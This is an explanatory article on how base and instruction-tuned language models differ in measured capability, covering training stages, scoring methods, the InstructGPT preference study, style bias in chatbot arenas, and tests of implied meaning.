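# Measured capability differences between base and instruction-tuned language models

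## Base models, instruction-tuned models and how they are compared

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers build the models that people talk to in two steps. They first train the network on a very large body of text, which yields a base model. They then train it further to answer requests, which yields an instruction-tuned model ("tuned model" for short). Comparing the two can help show what the second step adds, because they share an architecture and most of their training. The comparison is difficult, though, because the models suit different kinds of input and most tests favour one of them.

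### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a passage. The training program compares the network's predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts the weights to make that token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a main pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code. Pretraining favours true sentences over false ones only to the extent that they are more common in the text.

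Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) lists the differences: each example pairs an instruction with a good response, special markers separate the two, and only the response counts towards the error that training reduces. SFT therefore trains the model to write responses but not instructions.

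Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using human judgements of its outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) is trained to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The paper applied this procedure to OpenAI's GPT-3 using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which are small datasets compared with those used in pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, omits the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

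Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, puts a checking program where RLHF has the reward model. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)\big]$$

where $v$ is the checker's reward for output $y$ on problem $x$, and the second term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the model that training started from. The method suits mathematics, code and instructions that a program can verify. Developers combine the stages as they like. Olmo 3 Think went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, while its sibling Olmo 3 RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RLVR, so "instruction-tuned" covers models with rather different histories.

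A chat template is the set of markers that turns a conversation into a single string, including those that open the user's and the assistant's turns. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains that a tuned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. If the string ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the likely continuation is a reply; without that marker, the model may continue the user's message. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though both descend from the base model Mistral-7B, and according to the page, using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. A base model may have been trained without any of these markers, so testers must choose whether to give both models the same string or give each the kind of string that suits it. This choice can matter a great deal, and the best-known case is the Qwen2.5 base models.

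### What a bare question can and cannot reveal

Suppose someone types "At what temperature does lead melt?" into a base model, and it continues with "At what temperature does tin melt? Which of the two would you choose for soldering, and why?" This is a reasonable continuation, since a line like that often comes from a worksheet, where another question follows. A tuned model given the same line inside its chat template would probably write "About 327 °C". A grader would mark the base model wrong, but its output is hardly evidence about whether it can supply the figure, because nothing in the prompt indicated that an answer should come next. If the tester rewrites the prompt as "Question: At what temperature does lead melt? Answer:", the same base model may well produce 327.

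Sebastian Raschka, who writes on how language models work, distinguishes a model's capability from its response policy. Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, and later training changes how the model selects and presents it in response to a request. He adds that a factual question with a slot for the answer resembles ordinary text, whereas a request for only a one-field JSON object (a strict data format) sets several constraints at once, and pretraining does not specifically enforce any of them.

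When a base model gives a wrong answer, the tester cannot tell whether the model was unable to answer the question or was not attempting to answer it. Chan and colleagues call this the "instruction-following confound". Their example is a textbook that prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model might continue a multiple-choice question in that style, writing "C" and then explaining why C is wrong, and a program that reads only the first letter would record an error.

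Correct answers can also give a misleading picture of a base model's ability. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 matching prompts with "Sam made dinner" as the second premise, from which nothing follows about Ann. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds by copying whichever half of the first sentence had not been repeated. On the valid prompts alone, they would have appeared to reason logically. Partly because of this result, Chan and colleagues recommend that research on reasoning favour tuned models. The experiment does not fully support that recommendation, because it included no tuned models and so cannot show that tuning removes the pattern. It does show that a score from one kind of prompt is weak evidence for or against a base model's ability to reason.

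A model's default behaviour and what it can do with elicitation need separate measurements. Elicitation includes better prompts, worked examples, different sampling and light training. Ouyang and colleagues observed that GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting than the tuned version. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) draws a similar distinction for training, between fine-tuning that teaches a new capability and fine-tuning that brings out one the model already has. Tuned models can have unused ability too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), commercial post-training did not bring out everything the pretrained model could do on a task chosen because pretrained models do far better at it than people.

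The most common way to elicit a model's abilities is a few-shot prompt, which places a few solved examples before the question; a zero-shot prompt has none. The examples show a base model the task and the form of the answer, but Chan and colleagues point out that the model may pick up only surface features, such as the output format or how often each label occurs. The choice between few-shot and zero-shot prompts can also reverse a result. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, the tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi-K2 did better than their base models with few-shot prompts but 32.7% and 31.2% worse with zero-shot prompts. Some of that gap may come from the sampling, because the base models used a special decoding method meant to bring out step-by-step reasoning, while the tuned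 models used ordinary repeated sampling.

### Three ways of scoring

Likelihood scoring needs no written output. The scorer takes a question $x$ and a fixed list of candidate answers and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of each candidate $a_i$:

$$\ell_i=\sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

The candidate with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Longer answers tend to have lower totals because every extra token subtracts something, so many testers divide the total by the answer's length. This can change whether the model is marked correct. Suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the air, and "nitrogen" gets −2.1 and "carbon dioxide" −2.8 (the numbers are invented). The model is right on raw totals, but dividing by 8 and 14 characters gives −0.26 and −0.20, which makes it wrong. Another correction subtracts the log-probability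 that the answer would have without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher merely because it is common.

Scores also depend on the form of the candidate answers. In the cloze form, the prompt holds only the question and the scorer compares full answer texts, so the model needs almost no grasp of a format. In the lettered form, the prompt lists the options and the scorer compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so the model has to connect its choice to a label. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared such set-ups on base models in four languages. The cloze form gave the clearer signal for models of 2 billion parameters, and the lettered form became increasingly competitive for models of 7 billion and more. They also scored six Norwegian models, identical except for their pretraining text, under two set-ups that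 differed in several such choices at once. The two final rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Comparisons between a base model and its tuned version are probably also sensitive to these choices.

In generation scoring, the model writes a response, and a program extracts the answer and marks it. The format requirements are strict. The answer has to appear where the program searches for it, and the model has to stop before further text makes the answer hard to extract. Ettinger and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing Olmo 3, when they trained test versions of the base model on instruction data with and without special chat tokens. With the tokens, the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the model included the tokens in its output, which disrupted answer extraction. When they kept the template but wrote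 its markers as ordinary text, the score was 46.02. A model can therefore score zero under generation scoring even if it solves nearly half the problems with slightly different formatting.

In preference scoring, a person or another model reads two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The judge sees the whole output, not just an answer extracted by a program, so a correct answer followed by five invented questions will probably lose. Preference scoring is therefore the most direct measure of how useful a model is by default, but a poor measure of what a base model could do with a better prompt.

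*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that likelihood scoring is more common for pretrained models, while matching a written answer is standard after post-training. A reader who takes a base model's score from one published table and a tuned model's from another may therefore be comparing results from two different tests. Testers cannot always choose the method. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used likelihoods for models with public weights and generation for closed models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot access.

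### Which pairs outsiders can test

Comparing base and instruction-tuned models requires checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of both from the same family. Olmo 3 has the most complete set, since its developers released the base model, the tuned versions and the intermediate stages. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 also come in both forms. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used Qwen 3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version has no public base model, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Microsoft withheld the base model of Phi-4 over safety concerns, according to *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025).

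Closed models are harder to compare because outsiders mostly depend on what the developer publishes, such as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-3 with its tuned version, InstructGPT. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last available model of its family trained without reinforcement learning.

Some developers still release base checkpoints. The developers of K2-V2, an open 70-billion-parameter model, uploaded an updated one in January 2026. But comparisons published this year still rely mostly on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi-K2, which date from 2024 and 2025, and it is unknown how far their results apply to newer closed systems. Even within one model family, whether the base or tuned version does better can depend on the task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that the Qwen 3 base models were slightly better at choosing between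 "a" and "an", while the tuned models were clearly better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences that involved arithmetic. The paper's explanation is that the first task resembles pretraining text and the second resembles what tuning concentrates on.

### How much of a base model is still "base"

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the network trains on a smaller and more selective set of text. The network is still officially a base model at this stage, but the text can include assistant-style data, which the definition of a base model assumes is used only after pretraining ends. The published composition of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training set adds up to 13.9% question-and-answer text, 6.1% instruction data and about 8% reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written out step by step, many of them by existing tuned or reasoning models. Together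 these make up only about half a percent of everything the base model trained on, but they come near the end. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training with and without the instruction data and reasoning traces, holding the total number of tokens constant. The version that included them scored higher in every category of their base-model tests, with a mathematics average of 48.7 compared with 43.1 for the version without them.

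Olmo 3 is unusual mainly because its developers disclose so much. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes instruction data as an ordinary part of mid-training, and cites findings that a share of around 1% substantially reduces the instruction tuning needed afterwards. *MidTool* (2026) uses a 20.3-billion-token mid-training mix that includes records of models using software tools, formatted as plain-text chats. Training text from the web may also include chatbot output unintentionally, which is why *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a base model than Llama or Mistral.

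The measured gap between a recent base model and its tuned version leaves out the effect of any assistant-style training the base model has already had, and the amount of that training varies between model families. Chan and colleagues accept that the boundary between base and tuned models is fuzzy but defend it, arguing that developers select tuning data for correct answers and do not deliberately keep wrong ones out of pretraining text. This is accurate for web pages but less so for mid-training data. For one of the Olmo 3 reasoning datasets, the developers used a program to check the answers and kept only the traces that passed.

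## Human preference: why a small tuned model beat a much larger base model

The best-known comparison of a base model with its tuned version comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. Contractors compared outputs for the same requests and preferred those of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. The rest of the study suggests that they did so because the small model's outputs were more useful for the kinds of request OpenAI's customers made, not because tuning had made it more capable than the large one.

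### How OpenAI trained and rated the models

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They screened applicants on how well they recognised sensitive text, matched the researchers' own rankings of outputs, and answered delicate prompts. The contractors wrote the example responses for SFT, ranked outputs for the reward model, and later judged the finished models.

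Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying an earlier version of InstructGPT on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. However, contractors wrote nearly nine tenths of the SFT prompts, because few early customers phrased their requests as instructions. Customers supplied about four fifths of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the reward-model prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement.

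For each reward-model prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model $r$ learned to score outputs so that, for a prompt $x$ with a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$,

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, a contractor is expected to pick either one with equal probability, and when the scores differ by 2, the contractor is expected to pick the higher-scoring output about 88% of the time. For the InstructGPT version, the researchers also mixed some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced how much the model's performance fell on public datasets and made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

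The main evaluation used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The researchers measured how often each model's outputs were preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and they also compared some pairs of models directly. Contractors had put helpfulness first when producing training data but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the win rates should reflect more than a pleasant tone. But the contractors could mark down only the errors they noticed, and they had to infer what each customer had wanted.

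Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of direct comparisons (95% confidence interval). The result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model comes from the win rates against the common opponent. Those win rates also rose with each step, from GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, then SFT, then the models trained with reinforcement learning.

Two contractors who judged the same pair of outputs agreed about 73% of the time, which is well above chance, but most comparisons had only one judge. Small differences in win rate therefore mean little, though a win rate of 85% is far too large to dismiss because of disagreement between judges.

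### Whether GPT-3 had a fair chance

Bare instructions put base models such as GPT-3 at a disadvantage, as they usually do, in one of the paper's examples. The prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed courgettes. GPT-3 wrote the next step of the recipe, with an oven temperature and a baking time. InstructGPT began with nearly the same step but then listed the ingredients, including several quantities that the recipe did not give. Most people would prefer InstructGPT's output, although GPT-3 had not attempted a list.

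To reduce this disadvantage, Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix in front of each instruction. Two team members each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted their two best prefixes. The team used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a set of validation prompts. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% against GPT-3 without the prefix to 71 ± 4% against GPT-3 with it. This reduced InstructGPT's lead over an even 50% split by two fifths, from 35 points to 21.

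The 71% figure probably overstates InstructGPT's lead over a carefully prompted GPT-3, although the study doesn't show by how much. The researchers spent only two hours searching for GPT-3's prefix, whereas for InstructGPT they tried several learning rates and kept the versions that contractors rated highest. They used one prefix for every kind of request, while a customer with a particular task could have written examples to suit it. The reward model that chose the prefix may also have scored GPT-3's outputs inaccurately, because it was trained mostly on comparisons between outputs of SFT models.

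Another problem was that people who type into a page for InstructGPT write requests that suit it, as the researchers acknowledged. They therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models. These prompts often set up a pattern for the model to continue. One example has the heading "Baby name ideas for a boy", two names in a numbered list, and an empty third line. The researchers left out the few-shot prefix here, since the customers had already designed the prompts for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, though InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This is stronger evidence than the prefix contest, because many users had written the prompts for GPT-3 and for their own purposes.

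InstructGPT might also have learned the tastes of the people who trained it. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of people in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they learned carried over to new people. However, both sets of contractors came from the same two companies. In a voluntary survey of the original contractors, which 19 people answered, three quarters were under 35 and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Other groups of users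 might have had different preferences.

The paper also lists different sampling temperatures for the two models, but only for the sample outputs printed in an appendix. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely one, and higher values add variety. The researchers used a temperature of 1 for InstructGPT and 0.7 for GPT-3, because GPT-3 does poorly at high temperatures, and they thought this slightly disadvantaged InstructGPT. The paper gives a temperature of 0 for the automatic tests but doesn't give one for the outputs that contractors rated to produce the win rates. If GPT-3's rated outputs were sampled at a temperature of 1, poor sampling could explain part of its losses.

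### What the tuned models did better

Contractors also answered specific questions about each output. Averaged over model sizes, InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task, obey explicit limits such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and use language suited to a customer assistant. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a given article, where the output should contain only information from the prompt, contractors found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's.

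The closed-domain result is a real improvement in accuracy, but it requires no additional knowledge, because the prompt contains all the necessary facts. The model has to stay within that text. A base model that treats a news article as the start of a longer document is less constrained to the text, since the rest of such a document could well contain new facts.

TruthfulQA is a better test of whether a model's statements about the world are true. Many of its 817 questions invite a common misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. All the models received six example questions with answers, so the base models had a clear example of the task. Human raters judged the tuned models' answers both truthful and informative somewhat more often than GPT-3's. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the model behind the study's most famous result, which did slightly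 worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size that it was tuned from.

The size of the improvement in the larger models is also uncertain. Automatic scoring rated 25% of answers from the largest GPT-3 as truthful and informative, compared with 69% from the largest InstructGPT, but human raters found only a small improvement. In the preprint, Ouyang and colleagues claimed in their summary that InstructGPT gave such answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but also thanked two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains. In the NeurIPS version, they claimed only that InstructGPT did so "more often".

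Some of the tuned models' truthfulness came from caution. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the tuned models tended to give true but uninformative answers, whereas GPT-3 was more likely to state something false. The same caution could be unhelpful elsewhere. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and pulls the cannonball in. InstructGPT wrote that nobody can accurately predict the outcome, and it gave the obvious answer, that the pumpkin would be destroyed, as only one of several possibilities. A judge may well still prefer that answer to GPT-3's absurd one. The researchers suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

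Results on toxic language also suggest that tuning mainly changed how the models responded to instructions. When told to write respectfully, InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When told to write offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. If tuning had simply made the model more polite, its output should have been less toxic than GPT-3's even without the instruction to be respectful.

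Instruction tuning would not give a 1.3-billion-parameter model the knowledge of one with 175 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the small InstructGPT scored 55% and the largest GPT-3 scored 78%, both without examples in the prompt. Contractors could still prefer the small model because most customers' requests did not require the large model's full abilities, and because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the request.

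OpenAI gave much the same explanation when it announced the models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). It said that one way to think of tuning is that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. It reasoned that tuning had limited room to teach new abilities because it used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. The InstructGPT paper's figures agree with this. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The small training budget makes it less likely that tuning added much knowledge, but a model can learn some things from very few examples, so this is less direct evidence than the TruthfulQA and HellaSwag results.

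### Tuning on a different mix of tasks

If contractors preferred InstructGPT simply because it had been trained to follow instructions, other instruction data should have worked about as well. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by training the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with written instructions. They used about a million examples from each, far more than the 13,000 prompts used to train their own SFT model, and kept the versions that the reward model scored highest.

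Both models did better than GPT-3 with a bare instruction and about as well as GPT-3 with the winning prefix. Both did worse than the SFT model. InstructGPT's win rates against opponents of its own size were:

| Opponent (175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on contractors' examples | 73.4 ± 2% |
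| GPT-3 after training on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The researchers suggest two reasons why the FLAN and T0 models, which were tuned on public datasets, did worse. Public datasets favour tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets may also lack the variety of real requests. The comparison does not isolate either reason, because the FLAN and T0 models also had no reinforcement learning. However, this cannot be the whole explanation, because the SFT model beat them without reinforcement learning.

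The win rates therefore measure how useful the models' outputs are for a particular mix of prompts. On a set of mostly classification and short questions, the FLAN and T0 models might have come much closer to InstructGPT or even beaten it. InstructGPT's training prompts also came from the same source as the test prompts, though from different customers.

### Length and formatting

People can also prefer an answer for how it looks or reads. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Such judges could prefer a tuned model's fluent but wrong answer to a base model's correct answer that ended too early.

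Operators of public arenas, where visitors vote between anonymous models, have tried to correct for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the Chatbot Arena leaderboard for answer length and markdown (simple codes for bold type, headings and lists), which changed the ranking. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, extended the method to 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Their model of a vote between answers A and B is

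$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in InstructGPT's reward model, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, and $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the answers in some feature $f$, such as the amount of bold type, measured in standard deviations. Each $\gamma_f$ describes how strongly that feature goes with winning. Without the sum, the strengths give the raw ranking. With it, they give a ranking adjusted for the measured differences in style.

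When the statistical model included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that corresponds to a change in the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The 19.0% figure fell to 11.0% once Zilinskas and colleagues added length and several measures of language. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. Long answers also tend to contain more bold type and more lists, so the data cannot cleanly separate their contributions.

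These associations are modest for a single vote, but the full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The evidence does not clearly show that the adjusted ranking was better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven measures of capability that do not depend on votes. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the raw ranking was 0.72, compared with 0.70 after correcting for formatting alone and 0.64 after the full correction. These differences could be due to chance, and the comparison leaves out one of the largest changes because the index did not cover GPT-5.3.

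Voters may be swayed by formatting whatever the content, in which case correcting for it removes a bias. But better models may also organise their answers better, and then the correction removes part of what makes those answers good. We can't tell which explanation is right from the votes, because nobody varied the formatting while keeping the content the same. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend running that experiment and publishing rankings with and without the correction. They also found, in a statistical model that included only formatting, that bold type was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single exchange but only 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. Formatting may matter less when voters have seen more of a model's work, but users chose whether to continue, so other differences between these conversations could also explain the gap.

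Ouyang and colleagues did not adjust InstructGPT's win rates for length or style. Bold type is unlikely to have mattered much, since the outputs printed in their paper are mostly plain prose. Length could have mattered, although the instructions told contractors to mark down rambling answers. Adjusted win rates would also be harder to interpret when one model is a base model, because tuning partly teaches models to give complete answers in a suitable form. If a customer asks for a bulleted list, an adjustment that discounts lists would remove some of the credit a model earns for following the request.

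Many newer comparisons use a language model as the judge, which may make the problem worse. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a small check in which two people compared 30 pairs of answers, one in markdown and the other in prose. They chose the markdown answer 57% of the time, which is too few verdicts and too close to even to show a preference. Four of the five language-model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Win rates from judges like these would probably exaggerate a tuned model's lead over its base model if the tuned model used much more markdown.

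## Tests of implied meaning and instruction following

The contractors who preferred InstructGPT judged many qualities at once. Tests with a known right answer can isolate a narrower skill, such as working out what a speaker meant or keeping to a word limit. Tuning has produced anything from no measurable gain to a very large one on these tests. The size of the gain depends largely on whether the prompt shows the base model what form the answer should take and on how closely the tuning data resembled the test.

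### A test of implied meaning

An implicature is what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether language models can work out implicatures, using 600 short exchanges from an existing dataset. In each exchange, one person asks a question and the other gives an indirect reply that means yes or no. In their main example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." To understand this as a no, Esther has to know that working on Friday night would keep him away.

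The researchers wrote each exchange as a single sentence. For Juan's reply, the correct version ends with "which means no", and its twin ends with "which means yes". A model passes the item if it gives the correct version a higher probability. The sentences differ only in their last word, so if $c$ is the text they share,

$$\frac{P(c,\text{no})}{P(c,\text{yes})}=\frac{P(\text{no}\mid c)}{P(\text{yes}\mid c)}$$

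and the result depends only on which of the two words the model considers likelier after $c$. This is a lenient test. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.04, "yes" 0.03 and "that" 0.2 (the numbers are invented). It passes, although "that" is the word it would most probably have written. A model that guesses scores 50%.

Wording can affect a model's score, so Ruis and colleagues used six prompt templates. Three were ordinary sentences like the one above, and three were layouts with the headings "question", "response" and "meaning". For few-shot prompts, they drew solved examples from another 118 exchanges. Twenty people also took the test, with five judging each item. They averaged 86.2%, and the best scored 92%. Some items are hard even for people. In one, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it". The official answer is yes, because there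 is a bus.

GPT-3 scored 57.7% with no examples and 68.7% with five, the highest five-example score of any base model in the study. An early tuned model from OpenAI, text-davinci-001, scored 72.3% with no examples and 74.5% with five. GPT-4 scored 82.0% with five examples and 86.5%, about the human average, when the examples also included written-out reasoning. Written-out reasoning did not help the base models. It lowered GPT-3's score to 60.3%, and a 6-billion-parameter base model from Cohere fell to 29.2%, far below chance, because it often failed to answer yes or no.

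Ruis and colleagues concluded that a particular kind of instruction tuning is important for understanding implied meaning. Most of their comparisons cannot establish this, because they pair one company's base model with another company's tuned model, or with an OpenAI model of undisclosed size and training. The researchers also tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 slightly differently. Because these models' probabilities were unavailable, the researchers scored the generated answers instead, and every prompt told the model to answer yes or no. For the other models, only three of the six prompt templates included such an instruction.

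### The matched pair and the random answers

The clearest evidence comes from two Cohere models with 52 billion parameters, a base model and a tuned one, Command, which Cohere made by training the base model further. According to Ruis and colleagues, that further training is the only difference between them. The researchers also ran a control on these two models and two of OpenAI's, replacing the answers in the solved examples with random ones. The examples still showed that the response should end in yes or no, but they were no longer a reliable guide to which was right.

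| Accuracy (%) | No examples | One example | One, random answer | Five examples | Five, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere 52B (base) | 58.5 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 60.5 |
| Cohere Command 52B (tuned) | 60.2 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-3 175B (base) | 57.7 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 64.7 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 72.3 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.4 |

Command led its base model by 10.3 points with five examples but by only 1.7 points without examples, which is too little to count as a difference on 600 items. A tester who ran only the zero-shot version would have concluded that Cohere's tuning did not improve the model's grasp of implied meaning.

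Command's score rose from 60.2% to 72.0% after a single example with a random answer. Such an example can hardly teach a model to understand implied meaning, so Command must already have had most of that ability. Ruis and colleagues suggest that without an example, its probabilities for "yes" and "no" were poorly calibrated relative to each other. For example, a model might by default consider "yes" three times as likely as "no" after the words "which means". If Juan's reply doubles the likelihood of "no" relative to "yes", the model has moved in the right direction but still favors "yes" and fails the item.

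The two base models responded differently when the examples had random answers. GPT-3 kept about 7 of the 11 points it had gained from five examples, so most of its improvement also came from seeing the format. Cohere's base model kept only 2 of its 6.6 points. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the content of the examples matters for base models, which fits both results, though more weakly for GPT-3. However, about half of the random answers are wrong and could mislead a model that learns from them, so the test does not isolate the effect of format. A base model might lose points because it relies more on the examples, rather than because it is worse at understanding implied meaning.

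The score of Cohere's base model also depended on the layout. In repeated zero-shot runs, it scored 62% to 63% on the ordinary sentences and 54% to 56% on the labelled layouts. Tuned models also did worse in some formats. When the researchers put both versions of a sentence in a single prompt and asked text-davinci-002 which was coherent, its accuracy fell from 71% to 59% zero-shot and from 81% to 64% with five examples.

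PaLM, a Google base model, gives further reason to doubt that pretraining alone leaves models near chance. On a version of the implicature test in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, it scored 64.4% with no examples and 91.7% with two. That version leaves out items its creators considered ambiguous. Ruis and colleagues kept those items, and they argue that PaLM's score therefore overestimates its ability on ordinary conversation. The objection is fair, but PaLM would probably still score well above chance with the items included. They make up 189 of the 600 in Ruis and colleagues' test, and people scored 71.9% on them. If PaLM had guessed on those and kept its 91.7% on the rest, it would have scored about 79%, close to text-davinci-002 with five examples. This estimate is rough because the prompts differed, but it is about 10 points above GPT-3's best score.

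The Cohere pair is therefore good evidence that tuning can improve performance on implied meaning even after examples have made the format clear. But it is only one pair, and Ruis and colleagues could not examine Cohere's tuning data. If that data included many questions about what people mean in conversation, the gain would be weaker evidence of what instruction tuning does in general.

### One instruction per dataset or one per example

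Ruis and colleagues also divided tuned models into those trained with instructions for whole datasets and those trained with a separate instruction for each example. They found that only the second group did well.

Tuning by dataset was the earlier approach, and its best-known products are FLAN and T0 (both 2021) and Flan-PaLM (2022). Their developers took existing datasets, wrote instructions for each one, and reused those instructions for all its examples. They then tested the models on held-out tasks, which are kinds of task they had left out of the tuning. For example, a model tuned on translation and summarisation might have to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If its score rose, it had learned something about following instructions beyond the tasks it practised.

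The design worked well enough to make instruction tuning popular. The largest FLAN model beat its base model on most held-out tasks, although tuning lowered the held-out scores of smaller versions. T0 had similar success with a much smaller model. Flan-PaLM, tuned on more than 1,800 tasks, outperformed PaLM on average. But the held-out tasks, like the training tasks, came mostly from public benchmarks, so success on them is weaker evidence of how a model will handle an indirect reply in conversation.

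On the implicature test, Flan-T5, which has 11 billion parameters, scored 60.8% with no examples and 61.7% with five. T0, which is the same size, scored 55.6% and 47.0%. OPT-13B, a Meta base model of similar size, scored 61.0% and 67.4%. Tuning by dataset seems to have brought no advantage here, and the tuned models made worse use of examples. Ruis and colleagues did not find their worse use of examples surprising, because the developers had trained both models specifically to work without them.

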